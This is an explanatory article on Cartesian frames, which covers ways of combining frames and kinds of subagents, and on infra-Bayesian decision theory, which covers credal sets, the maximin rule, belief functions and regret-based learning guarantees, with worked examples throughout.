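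Swapping g and h turns a morphism from C to D into a morphism from D* to C*. So every definition or theorem about agents has a counterpart about environments, although Shah warns that the counterpart may not have a natural philosophical meaning.

### Choosing which part acts

To illustrate the ways of combining frames, Garrabrant's *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* uses the example of a mining robot, a drilling robot, and an AI supervisor that can override them. Let C be the frame in which the supervisor runs the mining robot, and D the frame in which it runs the drilling robot.

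In the *sum*, C ⊕ D, the supervisor decides which robot to take over and then what that robot does. The other robot carries on by itself. The supervisor's options are all those in A and all those in B. An environment has to specify what would happen whichever robot the supervisor took over, so it is a pair (e, f). An option a from A leads to a · e, and an option b from B leads to b ⋆ f.

The driver's larger frame is the sum of two frames, one with the seaside road and the highway and the other with only the country road. The country road's three columns are identical, so they collapse into one column containing 6. Pairing that column with each of the three kinds of weather gives back the larger frame.

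A sum can also contain environments that make no sense. Suppose a driver scores 1 on a seaside road in the rain and 7 in the sun, and scores 2 and 6 on a hill road. If we start with a separate frame for each road, their sum is:

| | rain on both | rain by the sea, sun in the hills | sun by the sea, rain in the hills | sun on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **seaside road** | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **hill road** | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

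If both roads always have the same weather, the two middle columns are impossible. The sum includes them because neither road's frame includes the weather on the other road. Garrabrant calls such environments spurious. He also defines a *sub-sum*, which leaves out some columns of the sum as long as each part, taken alone, still has a frame equivalent to its original one. We may delete the middle columns here because the seaside row is then 1, 7 and the hill row is 2, 6, as in the original frames.

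In the *product*, C & D, the environment determines which robot the supervisor will control, for instance because a human operator makes the choice. The supervisor needs a plan for each robot, so each of its options is a pair (a, b). Each possible environment is an element of E or of F.

C₂, the frame in which the agent can see the weather, is the product of a frame for a rainy day and a frame for a sunny day. The rainy-day frame has the worlds ur and nr in a single column, and the sunny-day frame has us and ns in a single column. The agent of the product makes one choice for each kind of day, which gives the four rows of C₂.

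Shah describes a definition of observation based on this idea. We split a frame into the environments where a property is sure to hold and those where it is sure not to, and then take the product of the two parts. The property is observable exactly when the product is equivalent to the original frame. If we split C₁ by the weather, we get the same two frames, but their product is C₂, not C₁, so rain is not observable in C₁.

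### Acting as a team

In the *tensor*, C ⊗ D, the supervisor runs both robots at once, so its options are the pairs (a, b). The environment is harder to define, because each robot was part of the other's environment and we now have to remove it.

An environment for the team is a pair of functions. One maps each option b of D's agent to the environment C's agent then faces, and the other maps each option a of C's agent to the environment D's agent then faces. For every pair of options, both functions must lead to the same world. This is the equation that defines a morphism, so the environments of C ⊗ D are the morphisms from C to D*.

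Shah has an example with a red button that Alice and Bob can each press. The worlds are coarse and record only whether the button was pressed. The frame for the two of them as a team has two options, pressing and not pressing, and a single environment in which nothing else happens. The team therefore controls whether the button gets pressed. For Alice alone, Bob is part of the environment:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
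|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **Alice doesn't press** | pressed | not pressed |

Alice can ensure that the button is pressed, but she can't prevent it. Bob's frame is the same with the names exchanged.

Can we recover the team's frame from these two? If Alice presses, the world is "pressed" whatever Bob does, so Bob must face an environment that presses the button. Similarly, if Bob presses, Alice must face an environment that presses it. The only open case is the one in which neither presses. The two functions have to agree about this case, but they can agree on either world. The tensor therefore has two environments:

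| Alice ⊗ Bob | nothing else presses | something else presses |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Alice presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **only Bob presses** | pressed | pressed |
| **neither presses** | not pressed | pressed |

The right-hand column doesn't belong in the team's frame. Shah explains this by imagining a third person, Charlie, who might also press the button. With Charlie present, Alice's frame would have four columns, one for each combination of Bob's and Charlie's actions. Three of these are identical, so the frame would collapse to the table we already have for Alice, and Bob's would collapse to his in the same way.

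Two different teams therefore have members with the same frames. Alice and Bob together control the button if Charlie is not on the team, but with him they can only ensure that it is pressed, so the members' frames alone do not determine the team. Garrabrant's solution is the *sub-tensor*, which may leave out environments of the tensor if doing so preserves each member's own frame. The button example has two sub-tensors, one for the team without Charlie and one for the team with him.

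The ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed the button. Alice's frame is then:

| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice presses** | both | only Alice |
| **Alice doesn't press** | only Bob | nobody |

Each pair of options is now compatible with exactly one world in both members' frames. The tensor has a single environment, and its four rows contain the worlds "both", "only Alice", "only Bob" and "nobody". This is the team's frame. If Charlie could press the button too, Alice's frame would contain extra worlds in which he did.

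The tensor is suitable only for agents whose choices don't overlap. If C's agent can ensure S and D's agent can prevent it, the tensor has no environments, because no world satisfies both frames when both agents use those options. For example, this happens when an agent that controls whether it carries an umbrella is combined with itself, since the combined agent could choose both to carry it and not to carry it.

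To form *par*, written C ⅋ D, we transpose both frames, take their tensor and transpose the result. This combines the two environments into one, and the combined agent's options are the morphisms from C* to D. The combined agent usually has no options. For instance, if the environment determines the weather in both frames, one environment could make it rain while the other makes it sunny, and no option could lead to a world that fits both.

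Par does give a result for Alice and Bob if only they can press the button and the worlds record who pressed it. The combined agent then has one option and four environments, like the powerless bystander. If we replace Bob with an agent that can choose any world, the par is Alice's own frame. We might therefore read par as the choices two agents have in common, since Alice and Bob share none and the all-powerful agent shares all of Alice's.

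| | options of the combined agent | its environments |
|---|---|---|
| **sum, C ⊕ D** | one from A or one from B | one from E and one from F |
| **product, C & D** | one from A and one from B | one from E or one from F |
| **tensor, C ⊗ D** | one from A and one from B | morphisms from C to D* |
| **par, C ⅋ D** | morphisms from C* to D | one from E and one from F |

### What makes an agent a subagent

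C's agent is a *subagent* of D's, written C ◁ D, if every environment e of C equals h(f) for some morphism (g, h) from C to D and some environment f of D. The choice of morphism can depend on e.

Alice is a subagent of the team, but showing this takes two morphisms. In the first, Bob presses, so the team presses no matter what Alice does, and g sends both of her options to "press". In the second, Bob doesn't press, so the team does what Alice does, and g sends each of her options to the team's option of the same name. Each morphism describes one way the rest of the team can turn Alice's choice into a team action.

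The requirement to reach every column rules out some pairs of frames that have a morphism between them. For example, the agent in C₃, where a meteor is possible, is not a subagent of the agent in C₂, because no environment in C₂ corresponds to the meteor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to one that formalises the "zoomed-in" view of Ben and his football team. Let Z be a frame whose rows are Ben's options, whose columns are his teammates' options, and whose cells contain the team's resulting play. The "worlds" of Z are then the options of the team's frame D. If we look up each play in D, we get a frame with a row for each of Ben's options and a column for each combination of what his teammates and the rival team do. In general, C ◁ D exactly when some frame Z over D's options produces a frame equivalent to C in this way.

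Every agent is a subagent of itself, and a subagent of a subagent is also a subagent. In the example of the corporation, an assistant who is a subagent of the sales department is therefore also a subagent of the whole company, a relationship the cybernetic model lacked.

Readers of Garrabrant's posts have also started putting the theory into a form that a computer can check. One reader formalising the results in higher-order logic found that the collection of all frames is too large to represent if agents may have infinitely many options. The results should still hold for finite frames, which include all the examples here. Another reader encoded an example in Avalog, a research theorem prover, but described the result as very basic.

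### Two kinds of subagent

Shah left the general definition out of his summary because he found it unintuitive. Instead, he explained two special cases that are easier to recognise.

An *additive* subagent faces the same environments as the larger agent but has fewer options. Up to equivalence, we get its frame by deleting rows from the larger agent's frame. A driver who knows only the seaside road and the highway is an additive subagent of a driver who also knows the country road. Garrabrant and colleagues also read this as a commitment, since a driver who knows all three roads has the smaller frame once she rules out the country road. We can think of the larger agent as choosing which of its parts acts.

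A *multiplicative* subagent is a member of a team. The formal definition uses three sets, X, Y and Z, and a function that gives a world for each triple (x, y, z). In the team's frame, the options are the pairs (x, y) and the environments are the elements of Z. The member's frame moves Y to the environment's side, so the options are the elements of X and the environments are the pairs (y, z). For Alice, X is what she can do with the button, Y is what Bob can do, and Z has a single element.

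Garrabrant's *Additive and Multiplicative Subagents* describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having "less refined" ones. For example, when Alice decides not to press, she narrows down what the team might do, but what it does still depends on Bob. The two kinds are named after the operations that define them. C's agent is an additive subagent of D's if D is equivalent to a sub-sum of C and another frame, which Garrabrant calls C's brother. It is a multiplicative subagent if D is equivalent to a sub-tensor of C and another frame, called C's sister.

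A single mind can be divided in both ways, as Shah shows with Alice's plans for dinner. Suppose she can cook one of two recipes or eat out at one of three restaurants, which gives her five options.

- In the additive division, one part of her chooses among the two recipes, another part chooses among the three restaurants, and Alice decides which part takes over. The options add up, since 2 + 3 = 5.
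- In the multiplicative division, a planner decides whether she cooks or eats out, and a lower-level part carries out the decision. The lower-level part needs a recipe in case she cooks and a restaurant in case she doesn't, which gives it 2 × 3 = 6 options. Together with the planner's two options, this makes twelve pairs. If she cooks, however, it makes no difference which restaurant she would have gone to, so the twelve pairs collapse to the same five options.

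Additive and multiplicative subagents both satisfy the general definition of a subagent. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that every subagent can be obtained by combining the two kinds. If C ◁ D, then C's agent is a multiplicative subagent of an intermediate agent, which is an additive subagent of D's agent. We construct the intermediate agent by deleting the options of D that never occur in the cells of Z. For example, suppose Ben's team never plays a long ball, whatever he and his teammates do. Ben is then a multiplicative subagent of a team that has given up long balls, and that team is an additive subagent of one that might still play them.

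### Rational members and irrational groups

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that subagents will help philosophers study the *independence thesis*, which holds that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. Conor Mayo-Wilson, Kevin Zollman and David Danks studied the thesis by asking whether learning strategies that succeed in isolation also succeed in groups. In their approach, a group counts as rational if all its members succeed, and the group has no actions of its own. A frame for the group would give it actions, so philosophers could apply the same standard of rationality to the group and to its members.

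A prisoner's dilemma, which is not one of the paper's examples, shows what this could look like. Each cell contains Alice's payoff followed by Bob's:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice and Bob each do better by defecting, whatever the other does. All four worlds are different, so the tensor of their frames has one environment and four options. If the pair values the total of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 4, either member defecting alone is worth 3, and mutual defection is worth 2. The pair would therefore maximise by cooperating, but if each member maximises their own payoff, together they choose the pair's worst option.

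We reached this verdict by assuming that the pair cares about the total, which nothing in the frames implies. The paper contrasts its approach with social choice theory, in which Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a group preference can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. A frame describes actions rather than preferences, and a group's options can differ from those of its members, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the construction of the group's frame. But to say whether the group chose well, we need to know what it prefers, and Arrow's theorem limits how we can derive that from its members' preferences.

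The paper raises further questions about whether the members' values agree with the group's, how much a member with different values can interfere with what the group does, and which members are most important to keep in agreement. It notes that similar questions arise about aligning AI systems. It also suggests that a single learner in models of how language evolved might stand for a whole community, with the community's members as its subagents.

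### Small worlds and large ones

The other main hope of Garrabrant and colleagues is that frames will help with Savage's problem of small worlds, which is that the best act in a simplified description may not be best in a more detailed one. The philosopher James Joyce approached this problem by studying how decision problems change as one refines them. Garrabrant and colleagues expect frames to help because one can use them to move between levels of description in both directions.

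Going from detailed worlds to coarse ones only requires a function that merges worlds. The reverse is harder because a coarse world could correspond to several detailed ones. In the paper, the agent's choice and the original environment determine a coarse world, and an additional choice by the environment determines which detailed world within it is actual. The same construction puts Ben's team in front of its rivals, with coarse worlds in place of the team's plays.

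We can test the hope on the snack example. Suppose the person enjoys an orange to degree 4, an apple to degree 0 and chocolate to degree 3, and that the coarse description lists both fruits only as "fruit", with their average value of 2. Asking for chocolate is then at least as good as not asking in every column of the coarse frame. This isn't true in the detailed frame, because if there are oranges and chocolate, asking gives 3 and not asking gives 4.

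Merging worlds is safe if all the worlds we merge have the same utility, because every cell then keeps its value. But checking this condition requires the detailed frame, which an agent doesn't have if it lacks the concepts to describe the larger world. Savage's problem is most serious for such an agent.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer these applications as directions for research but don't work them out in the paper. They say it would be useful to add a probability measure over environments, so that one could state within the framework that an agent maximises expected utility. They also want to add a theory of utility, which they expect to be easier.

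## How does infra-Bayesian decision theory choose without exact probabilities?

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is for agents that know something about their environment but too little to settle on one probability measure.

In one example, an agent can bet on each bit in an endless sequence. It knows that every even-numbered bit is a fair coin flip, independent of the earlier bits. It knows nothing about the odd-numbered bits, which might be constant, follow a pattern or depend on all the earlier bits. Before each bit, the agent may bet on 0, bet on 1 or not bet. A correct bet gains 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Betting on an even-numbered bit therefore gains 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 on average, but the agent has no basis for calculating what a bet on an odd-numbered bit is worth.

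### Why a single prior gives no guarantee

A Bayesian agent has a prior over exact models of the sequence, and averaging these models gives a probability for every bit, whether its position is odd or even. One of the two values always has probability at least 1/2. As long as the agent thinks its bets don't influence the bits, it expects to gain at least 0.05 by betting on that value, so it bets every time.

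Now suppose the odd bits come from a source that can calculate the agent's probabilities and always produces the value the agent bets against. The agent loses 1 on every odd bit and gains an average of 0.05 on every even one, so it loses an average of 0.95 per pair of bits forever. Adding more models to the prior doesn't help, because the source responds to whatever probability the combined models give.

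Predictions can also fail without an adversary. The agent that considered only two biases for a fair coin needed just one more hypothesis, but in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb considers an agent that starts with every possible bias, all equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it assigns heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip (Laplace's rule). If heads and tails alternate, this reasonably approaches 1/2. But if the sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent ends each run by giving a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up. After the four heads, it gives heads 6/9, and eight tails follow. Each run is twice as long as the one before, so the agent also takes longer to correct itself each time.

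Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why an agent considering a set of distributions couldn't just average them. She answered that averaging would give the agent definite predictions about everything, including the bits it knows nothing about. The agent must also be able to compute those predictions, so it would be certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute. She calls this a "dogmatic belief" and says it is false.

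A Bayesian predictor can sometimes learn the regularity in the even bits. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) discusses a result by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about Solomonoff induction, which predicts sequences using the same kind of mixture over programs as AIXI. If every even bit has the same value, Solomonoff induction eventually predicts the even bits with near certainty, even if no program could generate the odd ones. If the even bits are random with a fixed probability, Matolcsi conjectured that its predictions converge to that probability, but nobody had proved this when he wrote. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so the positive result doesn't carry over to agents with limited computing power.

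### Credal sets and the maximin rule

The infra-Bayesian agent represents its knowledge of the bits by the set of all probability distributions under which each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 1/2, regardless of the earlier bits. Some of these distributions make every odd-numbered bit 0, some make each odd-numbered bit copy the previous bit, and some make the agent's bets lose. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the distributions in the set.

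Such a set is a *credal set* if it is closed and convex. A closed set contains its limits. A convex set that contains P and Q also contains every mixture αP + (1 − α)Q with α between 0 and 1. For an urn with red and black balls, the condition "at most a quarter are red" gives a credal set, in which the probability of drawing red is anything from 0 to 1/4. The condition "either at most a quarter or at least three quarters are red" does not, because it allows 1/4 and 3/4 but excludes their even mixture, 1/2.

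The *lower expectation* of an option a with respect to a credal set K is

E̲(a) = min E_P[U(a)], taken over all P in K,

where U(a) is the utility that results from a. The *maximin rule* chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Replacing a set of distributions by its closed convex hull (the smallest credal set that contains it) leaves every lower expectation as it was, since a mixture can't have a lower expected utility than all of its ingredients. Requiring convexity therefore makes no difference to what the agent chooses.

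For a single bet on the next bit, the lower expectations are:

| | next bit is even | next bit is odd |
|---|---|---|
| **bet on 0 or on 1** | 0.05 | −1 |
| **refuse to bet** | 0 | 0 |

The agent bets on the even bits but not on the odd ones, and gains 0.05 per pair of bits on average, whatever produces the odd bits. In the penalty kick against the unfamiliar keeper, the lower expectations are 0.4 for shooting right and 0.3 for shooting left, so the kicker shoots right.

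In Gelb's main example, a powerful predictor called Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions. The four combinations of answers are equally likely. A player may bet on the answer or refuse, again gaining 1.1 or losing 1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks he has an even chance of getting each question right, so the payoffs favour betting and he plans an answer to both. The probability that both his answers are right is 1/4. In all other cases Omega can ask a question he will get wrong, so his true expected payoff is 1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.475.

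Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, also gives each combination of answers probability 1/4, but her credal set includes every way in which Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Any plan that includes a bet has a negative expected payoff under some distribution in the set. Refusing has an expected payoff of 0 under every distribution, so she refuses. Gelb points out that Bob could also avoid the loss, but only by believing that his bet influences the true answer.

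### The rule in economics

Economists knew this rule long before 2020. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave it its standard foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). Instead of assuming the rule, they derived it from conditions on an agent's preferences between acts. An act gives a lottery over outcomes for each possible state of the world, so one can mix two acts by mixing their lotteries. Their main axioms are:

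- **Order and continuity.** The agent can rank all acts consistently, and its ranking has no sudden jumps.
- **Monotonicity.** If one act gives a result at least as good as another's in every state, the agent likes it at least as much.
- **Certainty independence.** Mixing two acts, in the same proportion, with an act that gives the same lottery in every state doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers.
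- **Uncertainty aversion.** If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

They proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the maximin rule represents them for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions. If the agent also prefers at least one act to another, the set is unique.

Ordinary expected utility theory has a stronger independence axiom, which allows mixing with any act. The penalty kick shows why the maximin agent violates it. Shooting right has a lower expectation of 0.4, so the kicker is indifferent between shooting right and a lottery that produces a goal with probability 0.4. Suppose each option is now mixed half and half with shooting left. Tossing a fair coin between right and left scores with probability 0.5 however the keeper dives, because one of the two shots always works.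 Mixing the lottery with shooting left guarantees only 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, so the kicker now prefers the coin toss between the two shots. Mixing in a left shot removes the dependence on the keeper's dive when the other option is a right shot, but not when it is the lottery.

The coin toss beats both pure shots, but only if the keeper can't anticipate it. Suppose the credal set also allows the keeper's dive to depend on the coin in any way, as long as the coin is fair and the keeper dives left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 overall. In one distribution in this set, the keeper always dives to the side the coin picks for the shot. The lower expectation of tossing the coin is then 0, which is worse than shooting right. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel use only deterministic policies and treat any coin or random number generator as part of the environment. An agent may still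 randomise, but it must consider whether the generator is biased or whether something else can read it.

Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism builds on "imprecise probability", an existing field that uses sets of probabilities, although she had read little of it when she had the idea. She and Appel generalised the sets and connected them to the theory of reinforcement learning. Gilboa and Schmeidler's set summarises an agent's preferences at one time. In infra-Bayesianism, a set is also a hypothesis that can be true of the environment, and researchers can ask whether an agent will learn to exploit it.

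### Belief functions

The agent's bets don't affect the bits in the bit sequence, but in most decisions, what happens depends on what the agent does. A hypothesis therefore has to give a credal set for each policy. It can do this with a *belief function* H, which maps each policy π to a credal set H(π) of distributions over histories (complete sequences of actions and observations). When the agent updates on what it observes, it needs more general belief functions, which use other infradistributions in place of credal sets.

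A simple kind of belief function is an *infra-bandit*, in which each action has its own credal set of distributions over the next observation, and these sets stay the same every turn. Suppose there are three possible observations, a disaster and two harmless ones. The only constraints are that disaster has probability at most 1/2 if the agent takes action a, and that the two harmless observations are equally likely if it takes action b. An agent that mainly wants to avoid disaster should take a, because the credal set for b includes a distribution in which both harmless observations have probability 0 and disaster is certain.

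Kosoy and Appel prefer belief functions to sets of ordinary environments because different sets can give the same predictions. The predictions for a policy π are the distributions that result when π interacts with each environment in the set. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and considers two environments possible, one where the outcome is always 0 and one where it is always 1. Now add a third environment, where the outcome equals the action. If the agent's policy is to take action 0, the third environment is indistinguishable from the first, and if its policy is to take action 1, it is indistinguishable from the second. The third environment therefore adds nothing to either policy's credal set, and the belief function stays the same.

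Kosoy and Appel now refer beginners to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a sequence of posts with simpler notation. Gelb calls a belief function built from a set of environments in this way a crisp causal law, where "crisp" means it uses credal sets. She measures losses instead of gains, so her agent minimises the largest expected loss, which is the same rule with the sign reversed.

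Her sequence also covers models in which the world moves between states and a credal set gives the probabilities of each move. These models let an agent merge states it doesn't want to distinguish. Suppose a road is congested with probability 0.2 on most days and 0.6 on Fridays. A driver who doesn't keep track of the day can use one state, "a day", with a probability of congestion between 0.2 and 0.6. Any result the driver can guarantee in this coarse model also holds in the detailed one. Gelb gives an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for models with a finite time horizon.

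### A prior over hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent may have many belief functions as hypotheses, and it gives each one an ordinary prior probability. Let V(π, H) be the lower expectation of total utility when the agent follows π and hypothesis H holds:

V(π, H) = min E_P[U], taken over all P in H(π).

If ζ(H) is the prior probability of H, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

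V(π) = Σ ζ(H) · V(π, H), summed over all H.

This is Hutter's formula for an agent that doesn't know its environment, except that each hypothesis contributes its lower expectation. The agent averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. If every credal set contains a single distribution, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses about the odd bits. H₁ allows them to be anything. Under H₂, each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.8, whatever came before. The lower expectation of a single bet on 1 is −1 under H₁ and 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.68 under H₂. If the agent gives each hypothesis probability 1/2, the bet is worth −0.16, so the agent refuses it. It would accept a single bet only if it gave H₂ a probability of about 0.6 or more.

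The result changes if the agent can bet on a thousand odd bits. It can bet on 1 every time and stop for good before its total losses could exceed 10. Under H₁ it loses at most 10. Under H₂ it gains about 680, since it is very unlikely to reach the limit. With equal prior probabilities, this policy is worth about 0.5 × 680 − 0.5 × 10 = 335. It would still be worth adopting if the agent gave H₂ a probability of only 0.02. Over a long life, the agent will therefore test whether the odd bits follow a pattern, even though one of its hypotheses allows any sequence of them.

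### What learning guarantees

Learning theorists measure an agent's success by its *regret*, the difference between the result of its policy and the best result it could have had. In infra-Bayesianism, the regret of π with respect to H is

R(π, H) = max V(π′, H) − V(π, H), with the maximum taken over all policies π′.

For an agent that acts forever, utility is usually a weighted average of its rewards, with each turn counting slightly less than the one before. As this discount becomes weaker, the agent has more time to explore without losing much utility. A set of hypotheses is *learnable* if some choice of policies makes the regret under every hypothesis in the set shrink to zero as the discount disappears.

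Suppose the agent follows π and the true distribution P is one of those that H allows. Its expected utility under P is at least V(π, H), because V(π, H) is the minimum over all of them. This means it is at least max V(π′, H) − R(π, H), so if the regret is small, the agent gets nearly as much as it could guarantee from H alone. This holds even if H describes the environment only partly. If several hypotheses are true, a low-regret agent does nearly as well as the most useful of them lets it guarantee. But it may not get the best result possible in the actual environment. For example, if the odd bits follow a pattern that none of the agent's hypotheses describes, it may never benefit from that pattern.

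Some sets of hypotheses are not learnable. Suppose one hypothesis says that a particular first move leads to the highest reward forever and any other move leads to the lowest, while another hypothesis says the reverse. No first move has low regret under both hypotheses, and the agent can't correct a mistake afterwards. Learning theorists call such irreversible choices traps. Matolcsi notes that neither the classical theory nor the infra-Bayesian one has a good account of what to do about traps, although the real world has many, the most important being death.

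Any set of infra-bandits is learnable. The agent can learn by usually playing the action with the highest average reward so far and trying the others less and less often. Let v be the best expected reward per turn that any single action guarantees. If the agent keeps playing that action, that action's average reward will eventually be at least about v, however the environment chooses within the credal set. The agent will only prefer another action if that one's average is higher. In the long run, the agent's overall average therefore can't fall much below v. Kosoy proved a more general theorem for worlds with finitely many hidden states where the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever the environment does.

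If the set of hypotheses is learnable, the agent can also learn it by maximising V(π), as long as every hypothesis has nonzero prior probability. Maximising V(π) minimises the average regret, weighted by the prior. If this average is 0.01, a hypothesis with prior probability 1/8 can have a regret of at most 0.08, because 1/8 of any larger regret would exceed 0.01.

### Can a good learner still behave foolishly?

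Matolcsi tests these guarantees by looking for policies that have low regret but do something obviously stupid. Suppose an agent observes a bit each turn and has a wasteful action that always lowers its reward by 1 and has no benefit. It takes the wasteful action as long as the bits alternate perfectly between 0 and 1, and stops for good when the pattern breaks. If the agent's hypotheses are ordinary bandits, which give fixed probabilities for each observation, this policy has very low regret, because under any of these hypotheses the pattern breaks after about two turns on average. But if the bits really do keep alternating, the agent takes the wasteful action for its whole life.

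Replacing bandits with infra-bandits doesn't remove this flaw. Suppose that observing a 1 also gives the agent a loss of 3, and that a hypothesis allows any sequence of bits. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". Murphy can impose a loss of 3 per turn by always producing a 1. Alternating bits would lead the agent to take the wasteful action, but the agent would lose only 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 per turn on average. Alternation is therefore not the worst case, so the hypothesis doesn't penalise a policy for handling it badly.

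A hypothesis that describes part of the pattern does penalise it. Matolcsi's example is a sequence with a 1 at every square-free position (one that no square number larger than 1 divides) and a 0 everywhere else. Models with finitely many states give this sequence a vanishingly small probability, so a classical agent that considers only such models may have a flaw that this sequence triggers. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the rest can be anything. With the same costs as before, the calculation is:

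- If Murphy produces a 1 wherever the hypothesis allows it, two thirds of the bits are 1s, at a cost of 2 per turn.
- If Murphy produces the square-free sequence, about 61% of the bits are 1s, at a cost of about 1.8. The agent also takes the wasteful action every turn, for a total of about 2.8.

The second strategy is worse for a flawed agent. Without the flaw, the agent could have kept its loss to 2 per turn, so its regret with respect to this hypothesis is at least 0.8. An agent that has learned the hypothesis therefore can't have the flaw, even though the hypothesis describes the sequence only partially. According to Matolcsi, the main hope of infra-Bayesian learning is that a manageable list of partial descriptions might come close enough to every world the agent is likely to meet, but nobody has shown that such a list exists.

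An agent that maximises V(π) exactly can also choose badly if its prior is strange. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a large reward later if it keeps taking an action that lowers its reward now. The promise is false, and a new one follows. If the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses in which such messages are true, and very little to other hypotheses that predict Morse code, the agent can keep obeying for much of its life. This problem affects both Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent it in both cases.

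### Is the rule too pessimistic?

Kosoy argues that an infra-Bayesian agent does not look only at the worst case, because it has a prior over many hypotheses. A rule that looked only at the worst case would seem to require people to plan their day around having a stroke in the next few seconds, which nobody does. One of the agent's hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what it cannot know.

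The choice depends on whether the uncertainty is within one hypothesis or between several. Suppose a person can either work, which is worth 10 if no meteor strikes and 0 if one does, or say goodbye to their family, which is worth 1 either way. If their only hypothesis allows any probability of a meteor from 0 to 1, working has a lower expectation of 0 and saying goodbye has one of 1, so they say goodbye. If they instead give probability 0.95 to a hypothesis that rules out the meteor and 0.05 to one that allows any probability, working is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 and saying goodbye is still worth 1, so they work. A hypothesis that gives every option the same lower expectation does not affect the choice.

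Kosoy defends assuming the worst within a hypothesis, rather than the best or something in between, because it provides a guarantee. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gets at least the hypothesis's lower expectation, whereas a policy chosen for its best case may fall far short of that case. This justifies the rule for someone who wants guarantees, as Kosoy does for AI systems, but it doesn't show that an agent with other aims would be irrational to take more risk.

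Matolcsi objects that pessimism can interfere with learning even when the agent has the right hypothesis. The theory should let an agent learn that a hot stove burns without having to understand the rest of the world. He imagines an agent that has learned this and assumes that Murphy controls everything else, so it expects rain and a stubbed toe. When the rain stops, the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove, and it doesn't touch it. Then it finds a coin. Sunshine and a coin together are worth more to the agent than an unburnt hand, so Murphy would lose more by allowing them than he would gain from the burn, and they can't be part of a trick. None of the agent's hypotheses accounts for such good luck, so low regret places no restriction on what the agent does then, and it may well touch the stove.

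Matolcsi concedes that the story is somewhat unfair. The problem arises only if enough good things happen that none of the agent's hypotheses explain. If one hypothesis explains most of them, the agent can treat the few left over as a trick and keep its hand off the stove, just as the partial description of the square-free sequence was enough to rule out the flaw.

An obvious remedy is to add hypotheses that the stove burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c per turn, for many values of c. Ordinary good luck would then fit one of them, but each hypothesis needs a period over which to take the average. If the period is fixed, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the hypothesis depends on the length of that life, and the set of hypotheses may stop being learnable.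 Matolcsi illustrates this with the hypothesis that the stove will burn the agent for half its life and then turn things to gold. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove, whereas testing a fixed number of burns would take only a small part of a sufficiently long life. Matolcsi found no third way to define the average. He concluded in 2023 that the guarantees anyone could prove for infra-Bayesian agents in general environments were still "pretty weak", though better than those of the classical theory.

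## Who has tried to join the two, and how far did they get?

Nobody appears to have published a theory that joins Cartesian frames to infra-Bayesian decision theory. Searches for both names turn up no such proposal, although a thesis or research camp report may contain an attempt. Several people have done work that a joint theory could use, mostly for other purposes.

The two groups knew of each other's work. Garrabrant thanks Appel, among others, for conversations that helped him develop frames, and Appel ran an online reading group on the sequence as it came out. Each side also wanted something the other was working on. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped to add a probability measure over a frame's environments. Appel, writing as Diffractor, and Kosoy had listed embedded agency among the more speculative applications of infra-Bayesianism, and Kosoy told AXRP in 2021 that she had a programme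 for it. One of her reasons was that the cybernetic model gives agents only inputs and outputs, and what people value may not be expressible in those terms.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) instead relates its method to earlier work on imprecise probability by Peter Walley and Isaac Levi.

### The directions Garrabrant left open

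When Garrabrant finished his sequence on Cartesian frames, he didn't expect to write more about them for a while. He posted a list of directions for other people to explore and warned that some might be dead ends. Three of the directions relate to decision theory.

Garrabrant describes Cartesian frames as a calculus of what agents could do, and suggests adding utilities to analyse what they should do, but gives no definitions. A reader proposed using frames with utilities to tell whether a system's goal concerns the world or only its own inputs. Someone who wants a warm house would refuse a device that merely makes the thermometer read 20 degrees, while someone who only wants that reading would accept it. Frames offer a natural test, which is to merge all worlds in which the thermometer shows the same number. If worlds merged together always have the same utility, the goal concerns only the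 reading. The reader wasn't sure that frames would suit the purpose, and the test still requires someone to say which facts count as the system's inputs.

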